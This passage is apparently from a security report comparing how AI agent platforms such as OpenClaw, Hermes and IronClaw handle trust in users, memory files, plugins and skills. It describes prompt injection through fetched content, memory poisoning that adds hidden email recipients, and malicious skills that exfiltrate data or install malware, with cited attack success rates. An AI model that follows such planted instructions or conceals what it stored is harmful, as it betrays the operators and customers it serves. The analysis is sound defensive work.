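Nous Research's *Secure Hermes on a Work Machine* describes Hermes's command rules as a guardrail against "an honest-but-wrong agent" and recommends an isolated environment against a hostile one. The distinction has some merit because a mistaken model doesn't disguise its commands, so a list of dangerous patterns will catch many accidental commands that it would miss if an attacker disguised them. But the list covers only mistakes that somebody foresaw. It includes recursive deletes, but not sending Harbour Bakery's invoice to the wrong customer, which is probably the likelier accident for the wholesaler.

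OBPE uses the same check for mistakes and attacks. Millstone and colleagues tested it with four models against mock versions of two business services, Jira and ServiceNow, in 3,621 trials. They counted a failure when protected data entered the agent's context, when an exact protected value appeared in the answer, or when a forbidden change went through. In the main comparison, agents restricted only by instructions failed in 57.6% of trials, and agents behind the OBPE proxy failed in 0.2%. Agents behind the proxy also fulfilled the request less often, in 60.9% of trials compared with 79.1%, partly, no doubt, because some requests needed data that the policy withheld.

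### The company that runs the model

None of the four designs lists the model provider as a party. In most installations, the provider receives the whole context with every call, including the operator's mail, the agent's notes and the results of every tool. It also produces the text that the platform turns into actions.

If a sandbox and a tool policy can contain a model that a stranger has manipulated, they can also contain one that its provider has tampered with. They can't protect the data sent to the provider, because it has already left the machine. If the provider stores that data carelessly or an intruder gets into its systems, the operator's protected data is exposed even though every tool call was correct.

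This makes it hard to accept as written NEAR AI's promise, on its IronClaw page, that the user's data stays local and encrypted and "never leaves your control". IronClaw uses NEAR AI's own model service by default, and the alternatives include several other remote providers. The promise fits the stored database, and the whole deployment if the operator runs a model locally, which NEAR AI also supports. If the model is remote, the threat model should name its provider as a permitted recipient of whatever the agent reads. OBPE reduces that exposure as a side effect, since any field the proxy removes before it reaches the model doesn't reach the provider either.

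### People who message the agent

Hermes turns away anyone the operator has not approved. On most chat services, a stranger who writes to the agent receives an eight-character code, valid for an hour, which the operator has to approve from the command line. On email, Hermes ignores unknown senders by default, because an inbox may be full of unrelated mail.

A list like this controls only who may give the agent instructions. OpenClaw has a separate setting for whose words the model reads. By default, when an approved colleague replies to a message in a group chat, the platform may pass the quoted message and the earlier thread to the model, even if the people who wrote them are not on the list.

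According to OpenClaw, everyone who can message a tool-enabled agent shares the authority that the operator has delegated to it. If the wholesaler adds the agent to the company's Slack and lets all the staff use it, a warehouse assistant can ask it for the bakery's prices, or for anything else its tools can reach. The platform doesn't check whether that person is supposed to see the answer. OpenClaw reserves some tools and commands for the owner, but the staff all have the same rights to the rest. If one of them pastes in a hostile web page, everyone can be affected.

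OpenClaw uses a session key to sort messages into sessions, which keeps the assistant's conversation separate from the owner's. The key doesn't verify the sender, though people who report security flaws often mistake it for an access control. By default, any tool-enabled agent running outside a sandbox can list, read and search every session on the gateway, including other users' transcripts, so the assistant could ask such an agent what the owner discussed yesterday. The operator can restrict this access with a setting, and OpenClaw's developers recommend doing so when agents on one gateway have different levels of trust.

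Hermes also treats session identifiers as routing handles, but it checks the caller against the allowlist again before releasing output or accepting an approval. Nous Research promises that sessions cannot access each other's data, though this probably depends on the setup. By default, the agent's shell runs under the same account that owns the session database, so a caller who persuades the agent to read the database file could see data from other sessions. In any case, Hermes gives all approved callers equal trust, and Nous Research advises operators who need different rights for different people to run separate agents.

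### From one operator to a team

In May 2026, OpenClaw's documentation assumed one trusted operator per gateway and called this the personal-assistant model. By September, the wording had changed to "a single operator, or a team whose members trust each other", and group chats and multi-user operation had become supported deployments.

The rule changed less than the wording. The May text already accepted an agent shared by a company team, if everyone was inside the same trust boundary and the agent was used only for business. Neither version separates members' rights in a way that would stop a hostile colleague. OpenClaw now has named roles that limit what each teammate's connection can do, but its developers call them collaboration guardrails and do not claim that they isolate users from one another.

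The assumption has become harder to satisfy, though. An operator working alone only has to worry about their own mistakes. In a team of ten, each member relies on nine colleagues to be honest, keep their chat accounts secure, and use good judgement about what they forward to the agent. Someone who steals one of those accounts can make the agent do anything it is allowed to do for any team member.

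Users who may be hostile to one another need separate gateways with separate credentials, and ideally separate operating-system accounts or machines. The last part matters because two gateways under one account are not really separate. An agent with a shell on the first could read the files of the second. An April version of Nous Research's *Hermes Agent Security Policy* (2026) is just as direct, promising to protect the operator from the model's actions, "not from malicious co-tenants". (Tenants are people or organisations that share an installation but should not share data.)

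NEAR AI has been building a new version of its platform, IronClaw Reborn, whose production settings include a hosted multi-tenant mode, where one installation serves many customers. The first production version supports only policies that don't need a sandboxed process for each tenant. Until that changes, the separation between customers presumably depends on the platform's own code being correct.

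OBPE includes other tenants among its adversaries. The platform attaches the agent's registered identity to every call, outside the arguments that the model writes, so the model can't impersonate an agent with a looser policy. An OpenClaw session key does not prove identity. Because the registered identity belongs to the agent, two people who share an agent still share its rights. For multi-tenant deployments, Anthropic recommends keeping credentials in a proxy outside the agent. A manipulated agent can then misuse a credential while it runs, but it cannot hand the credential to another customer.

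### Fetched content and MCP servers

All four designs treat web pages, emails and documents as untrusted, but they differ on what an operator should do once an agent reads them. NEAR AI uses heuristics to scan and sanitise the text before it reaches the model. Nous Research also scans some files for suspicious instructions, but the setup it supports for agents that read outside content is to run the entire agent inside a sandbox. OBPE assumes that some planted instructions will work, so it limits the calls that can follow instead of trying to recognise the instructions.

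An operator can trust an MCP server in several ways. IronClaw's developers treat the server's address as trusted. The platform's general web tool refuses to connect to private network addresses, so that a manipulated model can't use it to probe the operator's internal systems. The MCP client has no such protection and connects to whatever address is configured. The developers argue that the address comes from the operator, never the model, and that anyone who could change the configuration would already control the machine.

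This argument is sound for addresses, but it does not make the server's replies safe to follow, since a server at the correct address can still return planted text. OBPE explicitly trusts the service behind the proxy to carry out the request it receives, but distrusts the text that comes back. If that trust in the service is misplaced, the service may delete the wrong record while the proxy's log shows a correct request.

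A local MCP server needs a third kind of trust, because it is a program on the operator's own machine. Hermes starts such programs with a short list of harmless environment variables, which keeps the operator's access keys from reaching them by accident. Nous Research warns that this "is not containment". The server can still read files that the operator's account can read, unless the operator puts the whole agent, servers included, in a sandbox. (Installed plugins and skills raise the same difficulty in a sharper form.)

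### Memory files: trusted state that the agent writes

OpenClaw keeps the agent's long-term memory in plain files (MEMORY.md and a folder of notes). Its security policy classes them as trusted local operator state, on the grounds that anyone who can edit them has already crossed the operator's trust boundary.

That is true of a person with a text editor, but the agent also edits these files as part of its normal work, and may do so just after reading something hostile. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) points out that anyone who can influence an update can influence later sessions.

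In the wholesaler example, a stranger's note in the bakery's October order gives a new billing address, and the agent saves it to memory. In November, the operator asks for the next invoice. Nobody has planted anything in the November orders, but the agent finds the address in its memory and uses it. Siu and colleagues would require the instructions to come from an authenticated source. A platform that treats memory as the operator's own state will conclude that they did, so the stranger's note gains the operator's authority just because the agent saved it.

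Ma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *ZoneClaw*, measured how much a sentence in memory influences an agent. They gave OpenClaw 30 office tasks and put a harmless convention in its memory, which asked for a short review of risks and assumptions in each document. No user had requested a review, but the agent added one in 14 of the 30 tasks, and in none without the convention. The agent never followed the convention when the user's instruction contradicted it. A policy in memory against unrequested additions reduced the count to four. Operators can therefore override a bad memory, but only if they anticipate the problem.

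An attacker's version is not much harder. Ma and colleagues planted claims in emails, chat posts, a developer forum and a marketplace listing, where the agent found them during legitimate work. They then started a new session with an ordinary request and no attacker present. In one scenario, the planted claim was a routing rule that added a hidden recipient to later emails. This attack is especially hard to notice because the operator's email still goes out correctly. Across four scenarios and four models, the attack succeeded in 372 of 480 trials.

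An attacker may need only one email to plant a false memory in an agent. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, trained a model to write such emails by testing drafts on their own imitation agent. The finished email had to work on the first attempt, with no feedback from the victim's agent. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent stored the false memory, did not reveal this in its reply to the user, and later acted on it. On 56 test cases, the attack succeeded 87.5% of the time against OpenClaw running GPT-5.4, and 71.4% against an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code SDK running Sonnet 4.6. It also transferred to Hermes. Attackers benefit because these agents often check mail on a schedule while nobody is watching, and few people read their agent's memory files.

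Other agents load memory in similar ways. Cisco examined a version of Claude Code that put the first 200 lines of its memory files directly into the system prompt. Filtering what enters memory is also difficult. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) points out that a poisoned entry often contains no command. The agent stores it because it looks like a valid fact, such as a new billing address.

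### The platforms' reply

OpenClaw's developers consider a report out of scope if an attacker gets text into memory and the agent later retrieves it, because retrieval is expected behaviour and prompt injection alone crosses no boundary.

The argument for this is reasonable. The threat model already assumes that somebody can manipulate the model, and a poisoned memory is another way to do so. At worst, it makes the model request something. If the sandbox and the tool policy would stop that request when the memory is planted, they will also stop it later. This would also explain why OpenClaw's developers rated the configuration flaw so differently, although the agent was again writing to files that the operator owns. A configuration change can switch off the sandbox, whereas a memory can only affect the model, which was never meant to be the safeguard.

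The argument holds as long as the boundaries are in place and cover the harm in question. On a default OpenClaw installation, the sandbox is off. Even a strict tool policy may allow the hidden-recipient attack, because the agent has permission to send mail. Sensible operators read strangers' mail in one session and handle payments in another, but if both sessions load the same memory, a stranger's text can still reach the payments session. OpenClaw's developers never promised to prevent this, but operators may not realise that "trusted operator state" includes text written by strangers.

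Hermes partly trusts SOUL.md, the file that describes the agent's identity. If its scanner finds suspicious instructions in a project file, Hermes refuses to load that file. If the scanner finds them in the operator's own SOUL.md, Hermes logs a warning and loads the file anyway, because the operator presumably wrote it and the agent's file tools need approval to change it. This exception does not apply to a SOUL.md that arrives in a third-party package. Nous Research thus bases trust on how the file got there, which seems a better test than its location. The weak point is the shell, which runs under the operator's account and can overwrite the file without going through the file tools.

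According to the same page, the Hermes gateway loads and runs every valid hook in a folder in the user's profile when it starts. Nous Research argues that no further consent is necessary, since anyone who can write to the profile could already run code as the user. In the default setup, the model can also write to this folder, because it is not on the list of paths that are off-limits to the file tools. A manipulated agent could therefore place a program there to run at the next restart. Nous Research documents the behaviour and tells operators to inspect the folder whenever they audit the profile.

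### Separating what an agent remembers from what it obeys

A platform could instead record where each memory came from. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) describes a system that labels every memory with a trust level when the agent stores it, based on the channel it arrived on. The user's messages get a high level, and web pages and tool results get a low one. Whoever writes the memory may lower the level but can't raise it above their own. The platform can assign the label without judging whether the text is true, but this also means the label alone isn't enough to decide whether to believe a memory, since an untrusted one may be accurate and a trusted one wrong.

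Ma and colleagues built a fuller version on top of OpenClaw that divides memory into three zones: a fixed policy that the user writes, a trusted zone that may guide actions, and an untrusted zone for claims from outside. One process reads outside content and can write only to the untrusted zone. The processes that plan and carry out tasks never read that zone. A separate gatekeeper may promote a claim to the trusted zone, but only after checking it against the policy and what the trusted zone already contains. With this design, attacks succeeded in 6 of 480 trials, down from 372, and the agent still completed the user's task in 458. The prototype separates the processes through their contexts and tool permissions, without enforcement by the operating system, so a flaw in the platform's code could undo the separation.

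For the wholesaler, the stranger's billing address would stay in the untrusted zone, and the November invoice would go to the old address. A genuine change of address emailed by the bakery would also stay there until the gatekeeper could confirm it from a source the stranger can't write to. The delay is a nuisance, but a careful bookkeeper would also phone the bakery before changing the address.

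## Should installed plugins and skills count as trusted code?

Suppose the wholesaler wants its agent to enter each invoice in the company's accounts, and a stranger has published an extension that does this. On OpenClaw or Hermes Agent, the extension could be a plugin, which would count as part of the platform once installed. On IronClaw, it could be a tool that the platform runs in a sandbox and always treats as untrusted. There are good arguments for both positions, but they mostly concern code, and a skill is partly prose.

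### The trusted-plugin doctrine

OpenClaw's security policy gives an installed plugin the same trust as any other local program on the gateway's host. The developers expect plugins to read files and environment variables (where programs often keep access keys) and to run commands on the host. OpenClaw provides a helper function that runs a plugin's commands with a time limit, but this is not a security control, because a plugin can ignore the helper and start the command itself. The policy calls such helpers a convenience, and the March 2026 advisory listed by GitLab was issued to clarify this point.

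Nous Research takes the same position on Hermes. The platform removes access keys from the environment of shell commands and MCP servers, but a plugin runs in the agent's own process and can read the keys from memory. Running the agent's shell in a container doesn't confine the plugin, because the plugin doesn't go through the shell. Sandboxing all of Hermes can keep a plugin away from the rest of the machine, but not from the agent, because the two share a process.

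The safeguard is therefore the operator's review before installation, which Nous Research calls "the boundary" for third-party plugins and skills. Nous Research counts an installer bug as a vulnerability in Hermes if it prevents operators from seeing what they are installing, but does not count a malicious plugin as one. OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions* advises operators to install only from sources they trust, pin exact versions, and inspect the unpacked code before enabling it.

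Much of the case for this doctrine rests on what plugins do. OpenClaw's plugins supply language models, chat channels, voice calls and web search, and some rewrite the prompt or intercept tool calls. A plugin that connects the agent to a language model must handle the prompts and replies. A sandbox could keep a malicious version of that plugin away from the operator's other files, but the plugin could still control what the agent does next. Running plugins in-process also lets people add features the platform's developers didn't plan for.

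Treating installed plugins and skills as trusted code also avoids implying protection that doesn't exist. A permission check running in the same process as the code it checks would be easy to bypass, and operators might rely on it anyway. Most people install desktop software on similar terms.

### IronClaw's untrusted tools

IronClaw runs these tools as WebAssembly, a format for compiled programs that can affect the outside world only through functions the host provides. IronClaw's *WASM Tool Sandbox Interface* lists six functions, which let a tool write to a log, get the time, read a file in the agent's workspace, make a web request, call another tool, and check whether a named secret exists. The last four require permissions, and a tool starts with none. The host adds access keys to web requests, so a tool can use a key without receiving it.

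| What the extension wants to do | In-process plugin on OpenClaw | Sandboxed tool on IronClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Read a file | Any file the platform's account can read | Workspace files, with permission |
| Contact a web service | Any address the host can reach | Only addresses on its list |
| Use an access key | Can read the key | The host can add the key to permitted web requests, but the tool can't read it |
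| Run a shell command | Yes | Only through another tool it may call |
| Change the prompt | Yes, directly | Only through its description and results |
| Keep running in the background | Yes | No, each call gets a fresh copy with a time limit |

With these limits, the wholesaler needs to know much less about the stranger who wrote the accounting extension. The sandbox also limits the damage from honest mistakes. A bug in an OpenClaw plugin can crash the gateway, whereas IronClaw stops a tool that loops forever. And if someone steals an honest author's account and publishes a malicious update, the update gets only the old version's permissions unless the operator grants more.

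This approach is less flexible, because a plugin author who needs something the platform's interfaces leave out has to wait for the platform's developers to add it. IronClaw has a separate interface for chat channels, so a channel evidently doesn't have to run in-process, but the developers had to design that interface first.

A sandbox also can't stop a tool from misusing the access it needs. The accounting tool must be able to read invoices and send them somewhere, and it could abuse both permissions. It can also influence the agent, because the model reads the description the tool supplies and the results it returns. IronClaw scans those results for leaked secrets, but a result can mislead the model without containing one.

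### Can an ordinary operator do the review?

The files in a package may be only the start of what an operator has to read. Snyk's *From SKILL.md to Shell Access in Three Lines of Markdown* gives the example of a short skill for looking up share prices, which tells the agent to install a package from npm, the main public registry for JavaScript. The operator would have to check that package, everything it depends on, and any script that runs during installation. The skill doesn't specify a version, so the next release could undo the whole review. (Snyk sells tools for scanning agents, but the example doesn't depend on its products.)

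OpenClaw has no built-in check that blocks dangerous code during installation, although operators can supply their own program to allow, question or block each install. It warns before installing a plugin from a new, arbitrary source, but it treats ClawHub as trusted, even though attackers have published malicious skills there. Installing a plugin can run code, so some of that code may run before an operator inspects the unpacked files.

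Adding a plugin to OpenClaw's allowlist also doesn't amount to approving particular code. According to OpenClaw, it trusts a plugin's identifier, not its origin. If the operator enables a workspace plugin with the same identifier as a bundled one, the workspace plugin replaces the bundled copy. The developers intend this because it lets them test patches. IronClaw, by comparison, checks a cryptographic hash of a tool's code when it loads the tool.

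Hermes' *Skills Guard* scans every skill downloaded from a registry for known bad patterns and blocks a community skill if it finds any, unless the operator forces the installation. Nous Research describes the scanner as a review aid and tells operators to read a skill's Python code and scripts as well as SKILL.md, because Hermes skills can run code as soon as the platform loads them.

Reviewing a skill takes two kinds of expertise, because an attack can be in its written instructions or its bundled scripts. Li and colleagues describe a demonstration by the security company Cato Networks in which a skill offered to make GIF images while a bundled script downloaded and ran ransomware. Someone who read only the instructions would have seen an image converter. According to Snyk, attackers in the ClawHavoc campaign on ClawHub used the instructions instead. Under the heading "Prerequisites", they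 told users to install additional software, which was the malware. A programmer who checked only the bundled scripts could have missed it.

Careful specialists can probably work out which permissions an honest skill needs. For *SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026), two of the researchers independently listed the permissions required by each of a set of safe skills, which they could inspect and run. They agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement). But the owner of a small wholesale business has less expertise and time, and the author of a malicious skill will be trying to mislead them.

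Even an expert review covers only what exists at the time. Li and colleagues describe two demonstrations of this:

- The security company SafeDep showed that a script can name a dependency without fixing its version. The dependency is harmless or doesn't exist during the review, and the attacker publishes the malicious version afterwards.
- Researchers at Air Security submitted a skill to a community repository, whose maintainers reviewed and merged it. The skill told agents to consult a documentation page that the researchers controlled. They later put the attack on that page and gained control of more than 26,000 agents. Every scanner they tried had passed the skill.

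The second weakness is common. Air Security also surveyed 142,836 published skills and found that 17,822 relied on outside instructions that somebody could change later.

A platform can at least detect changes to a skill's own files. Zeph, an agent platform published under the name bug-ops, stores a hash of each SKILL.md and by default puts the skill back in quarantine if the hash no longer matches. This would catch an altered instruction file, but not the Air Security attack, which left the skill's files unchanged.

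Operators should still review what they install, because some attacks are crude enough to spot. But review depends on the operator's expertise and can't cover code or text that arrives later, so it is a weak basis for a security boundary, particularly on a platform aimed at people who don't read code.

### Why skills are harder than plugins

OpenClaw describes compatible bundles, which mostly contain skills, as safer by default than native plugins. They are safer in one sense, because OpenClaw doesn't load their code into its own process. But while a sandbox can confine a plugin by restricting the access its code needs to do harm, a skill's instructions need no access of their own, because the agent carries them out with whatever access it already has.

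If the wholesaler runs the invoice skill's scripts in a sandbox with no network connection, the scripts can't send the customer list anywhere. But SKILL.md could contain an instruction to email the list to an outside "reconciliation service" after each invoice. If the agent follows this instruction, it sends the list with its own mail tool, which runs outside the sandbox, without using the scripts.

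Li and colleagues describe the problem with two sets. A contains every action available to the agent, and D is the subset of A that a skill declares. The user agrees to D, perhaps after reading the files, but the Agent Skills specification doesn't require a platform to confine the skill to D, so the skill's instructions can direct the agent to do anything in A. For the invoice skill, D covers orders, contacts, invoices and mail, while A may also include the shell, the browser and the owner's calendar. On platforms that add no limits of their own, one approval covers all of A in every later session, even if the skill's author changes the instructions.

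Li and colleagues trace this partly to the lack of any separation between instructions and data. A platform can mark an email's text as untrusted and train the model to give it less weight. That defence doesn't work for a skill, because its text is supposed to be instructions. The platform gives a malicious sentence in the file the same authority as the useful ones. To tell them apart, a checker would need a precise account of what the skill is meant to do, and the short description at the top of the file is too vague.

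That description is a risk because it enters the context at startup, where a planted sentence can affect the model even if the agent never uses the skill. A reviewer who reads the main instructions closely but skims the header may miss the part that reaches the model in every session.

### The context plane and the action plane

Pan and colleagues separate a skill's influence into two planes. The context plane is what the skill brings into the model's context, such as instructions, examples, retrieved documents and hidden assumptions. The action plane is what the skill causes the agent to do, including opening files, running code, using the network and delegating work to other agents. An ordinary script sandbox restricts only the part of the action plane that goes through the scripts.

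A sandbox may have little to restrict in many skills. Pan and colleagues read 1,260 published skills and found that 476 contained no explicit instruction to act on a particular resource, such as a file or a website. Such skills can still change how the agent does a task.

SkillGuard checks each of the agent's tool calls against a list of permissions for the active skill. It was tested on 50 skills with malicious instructions added, using three coding agents with fairly small models. The permission lists came from the safe versions of the skills. Some of the added instructions blended in with the skill's normal work ("contextual" attacks) and others were blunt ("obvious" attacks).

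| | Without SkillGuard | With SkillGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual attacks that succeeded | 35.3% | 20.7% |
| Obvious attacks that succeeded | 36.7% | 18.0% |
| Legitimate tasks completed, under contextual attack | 87.1% | 80.6% |

About half of the successful attacks remained with SkillGuard on. With Google's Gemini CLI, the weakest of the three agents in this test, contextual attacks still succeeded in 54% of runs. The test automatically approved every request that a skill's permission list covered, so an attentive user might have stopped more attacks.

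Pan and colleagues found that the attacks that got through typically fell into two groups. Some reused permissions the skill legitimately needed. For example, an email skill contained an instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outside address "for monitoring", which requires the same permissions as sending any other email. Others changed only the content of the work. A document-editing skill contained an instruction to replace politically sensitive words, and the agent did so with its ordinary permission to edit the file.

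SkillGuard has a permission for loading outside material into the context, but it makes its decisions when the agent calls a tool. By then, the skill's own instructions have already reached the model. More specific permissions, such as a list of approved recipients, would stop the inbox from being forwarded, but they wouldn't help with the altered document because the file, tool and user are all correct in that case.

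### Taking tools away while a skill is active

IronClaw limits the damage more bluntly. It fully trusts skills that the user has placed in a local folder, but not those installed from a registry. While a registry skill is active, IronClaw removes all but eight tools from the list it sends to the model. The remaining tools can search and read memory, tell the time, handle simple data and look up skills. If several skills are active, IronClaw applies the limit for the least trusted one to all of them, so a registry skill can't use a trusted skill's tools.

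Removing a tool from the model's view is a reliable protection only if the platform also rejects calls to that tool. The developers argue that nobody can manipulate the model into calling a tool it doesn't know exists, but a malicious skill could mention the shell tool by name. If the platform rejects such calls, this approach has an advantage over review because it works even when nobody has noticed the malicious sentence.

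This severely limits what skills can do. If the invoice skill were installed from a registry, it couldn't write an invoice or send an email, and even a trusted accounting tool would be unavailable while the skill was active. Zeph's milder quarantine blocks the shell, file writing and web scraping but leaves other tools under the normal rules, so those rules determine whether a quarantined skill could email the customer list.

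An IronClaw user who wants the invoice skill to work can copy it into the local folder, where it gets access to every tool. The platform then treats the stranger's text as the user's own, so protection depends on whether the user read it carefully. Although IronClaw doesn't trust third-party tools, it relies on much the same review as OpenClaw and Hermes do for any skill that needs to act.

### What the platform can still promise

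A promise that plugins stay within their declared authority would mean different things on IronClaw and OpenClaw. On IronClaw, a tester can write a malicious tool, give it permission to contact one web address, and check whether it can reach another. If it can, the platform has failed to enforce the tool's permissions. On OpenClaw, a plugin that contacts an undeclared address shows only that the operator chose a bad plugin, because the developers never said the platform would stop it.

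On OpenClaw and Hermes, the promise that plugins will stay within their declared authority is an assumption that the operator has installed only well-behaved plugins. Common Criteria evaluators wouldn't test that assumption. A threat model may reasonably include it, but should present it as the operator's responsibility, not as one of the platform's protections.

The assumption also affects guarantees that don't mention plugins. An in-process plugin can change another tool's parameters, so a rule that invoices go only to the customer's billing contact holds only if no installed plugin changes the address. The operator also can't rely on the platform's records to find a malicious plugin. Ge's containment test requires information about what the plugin did, but a plugin that opens a file directly makes no tool call for the platform to record, and it may be able to alter the records of other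 calls.

Platforms that trust their plugins can still make narrower promises that a tester could check. They can promise to load only plugins the operator has enabled, to stop anyone without the operator's rights from adding one, and to show the operator exactly what is being installed. These promises don't limit what an enabled plugin does, but each helps ensure that the operator knowingly chose to enable it.

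For skills, it is more useful for a platform to make promises about what the agent will do than about the skill itself. The platform can't guarantee that the invoice skill's instructions are honest, and the wholesaler may not be able to tell whether they are. But it could promise that the agent will email an invoice only to the billing contact on file, whatever any skill tells it to do. To keep that promise, the platform has to check the recipient in code that neither the skill nor the model can change.

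## How is authority declared, and who may widen it?

A platform can check an invoice's recipient only against a limit that someone (such as the skill's author, the operator, or the user who asks for the invoice) has written down. Who can change the limit afterwards matters just as much, because a limit doesn't constrain an agent that can edit it.

### Five forms of declaration

| Form | Who writes it? | Who approves it? | What enforces it? |
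|---|---|---|---|
| Skill description | The skill's author | The operator, by installing the skill | Nothing; the model reads it as guidance |
| Permission manifest | Usually the author of the skill or tool | The operator or user, at installation or first use | The platform, if it supports manifests |
| Operator's tool policy | The operator | The operator | The platform, which withholds tools or rejects calls |
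| Task-scoped token | Software, when a task starts | The user, or a policy the operator set earlier | The service that receives the token |
| Approved session intent | Software, from the user's request | The user, before the work starts | The platform, at each tool call |

A skill's description doesn't limit what an agent will do, even if it reads like a limit. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) calls it a common misconception that a skill specifies a precise workflow. The model chooses the tools at runtime, so the same skill can lead to different calls depending on the model, the task and the rest of the context. The invoice skill's description might state that it creates invoices and emails them to customers, but even an honest author can't say exactly what an agent will do with the skill.

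A permission manifest is a machine-readable list, so a platform can check each call against it. An operator writing a tool policy has no reason to add unneeded permissions, but the policy usually covers a whole agent, so it has to allow whatever any of the agent's tasks might need.

A task-scoped token is a credential that works for one task and then expires. For Harbour Bakery's October invoice, the token might give access to the bakery's October orders but no other customer's. The order system itself checks the token, so the limit holds even if the agent platform makes a mistake. This only works if the service supports such narrow tokens, and common OAuth scopes are much broader.

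With an approved session intent, the platform turns the user's request into a short list of permitted actions, which the user then confirms. Here the list might allow the agent to read the bakery's October orders, write one invoice, and email it to the contact on file. The platform has to finalize this list before the agent reads anything from outside. If it drew up the list after the agent had read the order notes, the stranger's address could end up on it.

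A platform that uses several declarations also has to decide how to combine them. Let M be the permissions in the manifest, O those in the operator's policy and T those for the current task. If an action must appear in all three (M ∩ O ∩ T), an author who pads the manifest gains nothing that the operator and the task don't already allow. If appearing in one is enough (M ∪ O ∪ T), the manifest's author, who may be a stranger to the operator, can grant any permission by listing it.

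### Why a self-reported declaration is only a claim

A skill's author claims in the manifest that the skill will use only the listed permissions and that it needs all of them. The platform can enforce the first claim by rejecting every undeclared call. An author who leaves out a permission then only breaks the skill.

Enforcement cannot confirm an author's explanation of why a skill needs a permission. An author who wants the wholesaler's customer list can declare web.post and say the skill needs it to look up exchange rates, and the platform will allow the upload. An operator can test the explanation by removing the permission and checking whether invoices still go out, but few will do this for every skill they install.

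### How SkillGuard uses a manifest

SkillGuard, the permission system that cut successful attacks by malicious skills roughly in half, adds an enforced manifest to agents that don't have one. Pan and colleagues describe how it works:

1. The manifest lists capabilities, such as reading a file or posting to the web. Each entry has an effect (allow, confirm or deny), a priority for settling conflicts, and optional constraints, such as "only files in the workspace".
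2. SkillGuard starts each session with the workspace's default permissions. When the agent loads a skill, SkillGuard adds the permissions in that skill's manifest.
3. Before each tool call, SkillGuard translates the tool's name into a capability. The same manifest can therefore work with agents that name their tools differently.
4. SkillGuard compares the call with the session's permissions and their constraints. If the call needs confirmation, the user can allow it once, allow it for the session, or deny it. Approval for the session keeps the original constraints, so it saves the user from further prompts without extending what the skill may reach.
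5. If the call is a shell command, a read-only helper agent examines the command and any workspace scripts it refers to, and lists the capabilities they need. SkillGuard checks those too, and blocks the command if the analysis fails.

The last step catches attacks that a simple check on tool names would miss. In one test, a document-editing skill contained an instruction to run a script called file_backup.py, which sent the user's document to an attacker's server. The helper found that the script needed permission to post to the web, which the manifest didn't include, so SkillGuard blocked the script. The helper has a weakness, since it appears to be a language model reading code that an attacker may have written.

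Pan and colleagues describe SkillGuard's handling of undeclared capabilities inconsistently. In one passage it asks the user what to do, and in another it blocks the call, as it did in the tests. Asking is more convenient, but it lets a skill request wider authority in the middle of a task, when the user mostly wants the task finished.

The permission categories seem broad enough. Pan and colleagues found 1,408 references to protected objects, such as files, secrets and outside services, in published skills, and their categories covered all but one. However, SkillGuard's effectiveness varied widely across the three agents. Each pair of figures in this table gives the rate without SkillGuard and then with it.

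| Agent and model | Contextual attacks that succeeded | Obvious attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed, under contextual attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, Gemini Flash 2.5 | 78% → 54% | 56% → 36% | 92.9% → 92.9% |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.4-mini | 24% → 6% | 48% → 14% | 97.6% → 78.0% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4% → 2% | 6% → 4% | 70.7% → 70.7% |

SkillGuard protected Codex the most, but Codex accounted for the whole net loss in completed tasks. Pan and colleagues suggest that SkillGuard blocked legitimate steps whose permissions the manifests had left out. The Claude Code figures are weak evidence about SkillGuard, because each drop is one attack out of 50. Claude Code often refused suspicious instructions without SkillGuard's help, and it also failed to finish many complicated tasks, which would have stopped some attacks too.

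SkillGuard increased token use by 24.7% on average. Codex took nearly twice as long per run (365 seconds, up from 190) because it tended to make a new plan after each refusal. Claude Code's runs became shorter because it usually stopped when SkillGuard blocked something.

These results probably don't apply to skills that are malicious from the start. The manifests came from the skills' safe versions, so the tests resemble an attacker tampering with a skill after an honest review. An attacker who wrote the manifest could have declared web access "for backups", and file_backup.py would have matched the declaration.

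When an agent loads several skills, one skill may also be able to use permissions meant for another. SkillGuard checks calls against the session's permissions, apparently regardless of which skill prompted them. If the wholesaler's agent also loads a market-research skill that may post to websites, an instruction hidden in the invoice skill could use that permission. IronClaw avoids this by applying the limits of the least trusted active skill to every active skill.

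### Mobile permissions and approval fatigue

SkillGuard's manifest and prompts follow the example of Android, where an app declares its permissions in advance and the user grants them before the app can use features such as the camera or contacts. Pirch and colleagues want something similar for skills, so that a weather skill can't read private email and a summarising skill can't send web requests. They call IronClaw's four permissions for sandboxed tools coarse and say finer control remains uncommon.

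They also expect agents to inherit two problems from phones. People who get too many prompts stop reading them (approval fatigue), and users tend to grant more access than an app needs. A malicious skill can exploit both, for example by asking for something dangerous after a series of harmless requests.

Fatigue could easily be worse with agents. Pan and colleagues rated the permissions that published skills need and put 53% in the "dangerous" level, at which SkillGuard asks the user, and another 22% in the more restricted "system" level. If the wholesaler's owner has to confirm 40 invoice emails a day, the owner probably won't read the fortieth address as carefully as the first.

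Pirch and colleagues recommend permissions that are specific, understandable and tied to behaviour that users can observe. "Allow web.post?" meets none of these criteria. A better prompt would say that the agent is about to send Harbour Bakery's invoice to an address that isn't on file. The platform should generate that sentence from the actual call, because a manipulated model could describe the same email as routine.

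Better still, the operator can set a policy that allows invoices to go to known billing contacts without a prompt and requires one only for exceptions. The owner might then see one prompt a month and be more likely to read it.

### What does an installation approve?

Depending on the platform, operators who install a skill or plugin may be approving a name, a particular set of files, a list of permissions, or whatever the publisher releases from then on, though they usually think they are approving what it does. The approval generally lasts until somebody removes the skill or plugin.

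Approving a name is risky because someone else can take control of it. *Plugin4Shell*, a report published by the security company AIR on September 17, 2026, cites the company's earlier finding that hijackers had taken over the repositories behind 925 skills already in use, affecting 134,000 agents. If an approval covers only the name, users don't have to approve anything new after such a takeover.

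The usual remedy is to tie the approval to one version of the plugin. Git, which most programmers use to track changes to code, gives each saved snapshot of a project (a commit) a 40-character identifier. A marketplace can review a plugin at one commit and "pin" that commit, meaning that agents should install exactly that version. If the plugin's author changes the code, the marketplace reviews the new commit before moving the pin.

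### Plugin4Shell: a pin that nobody checked

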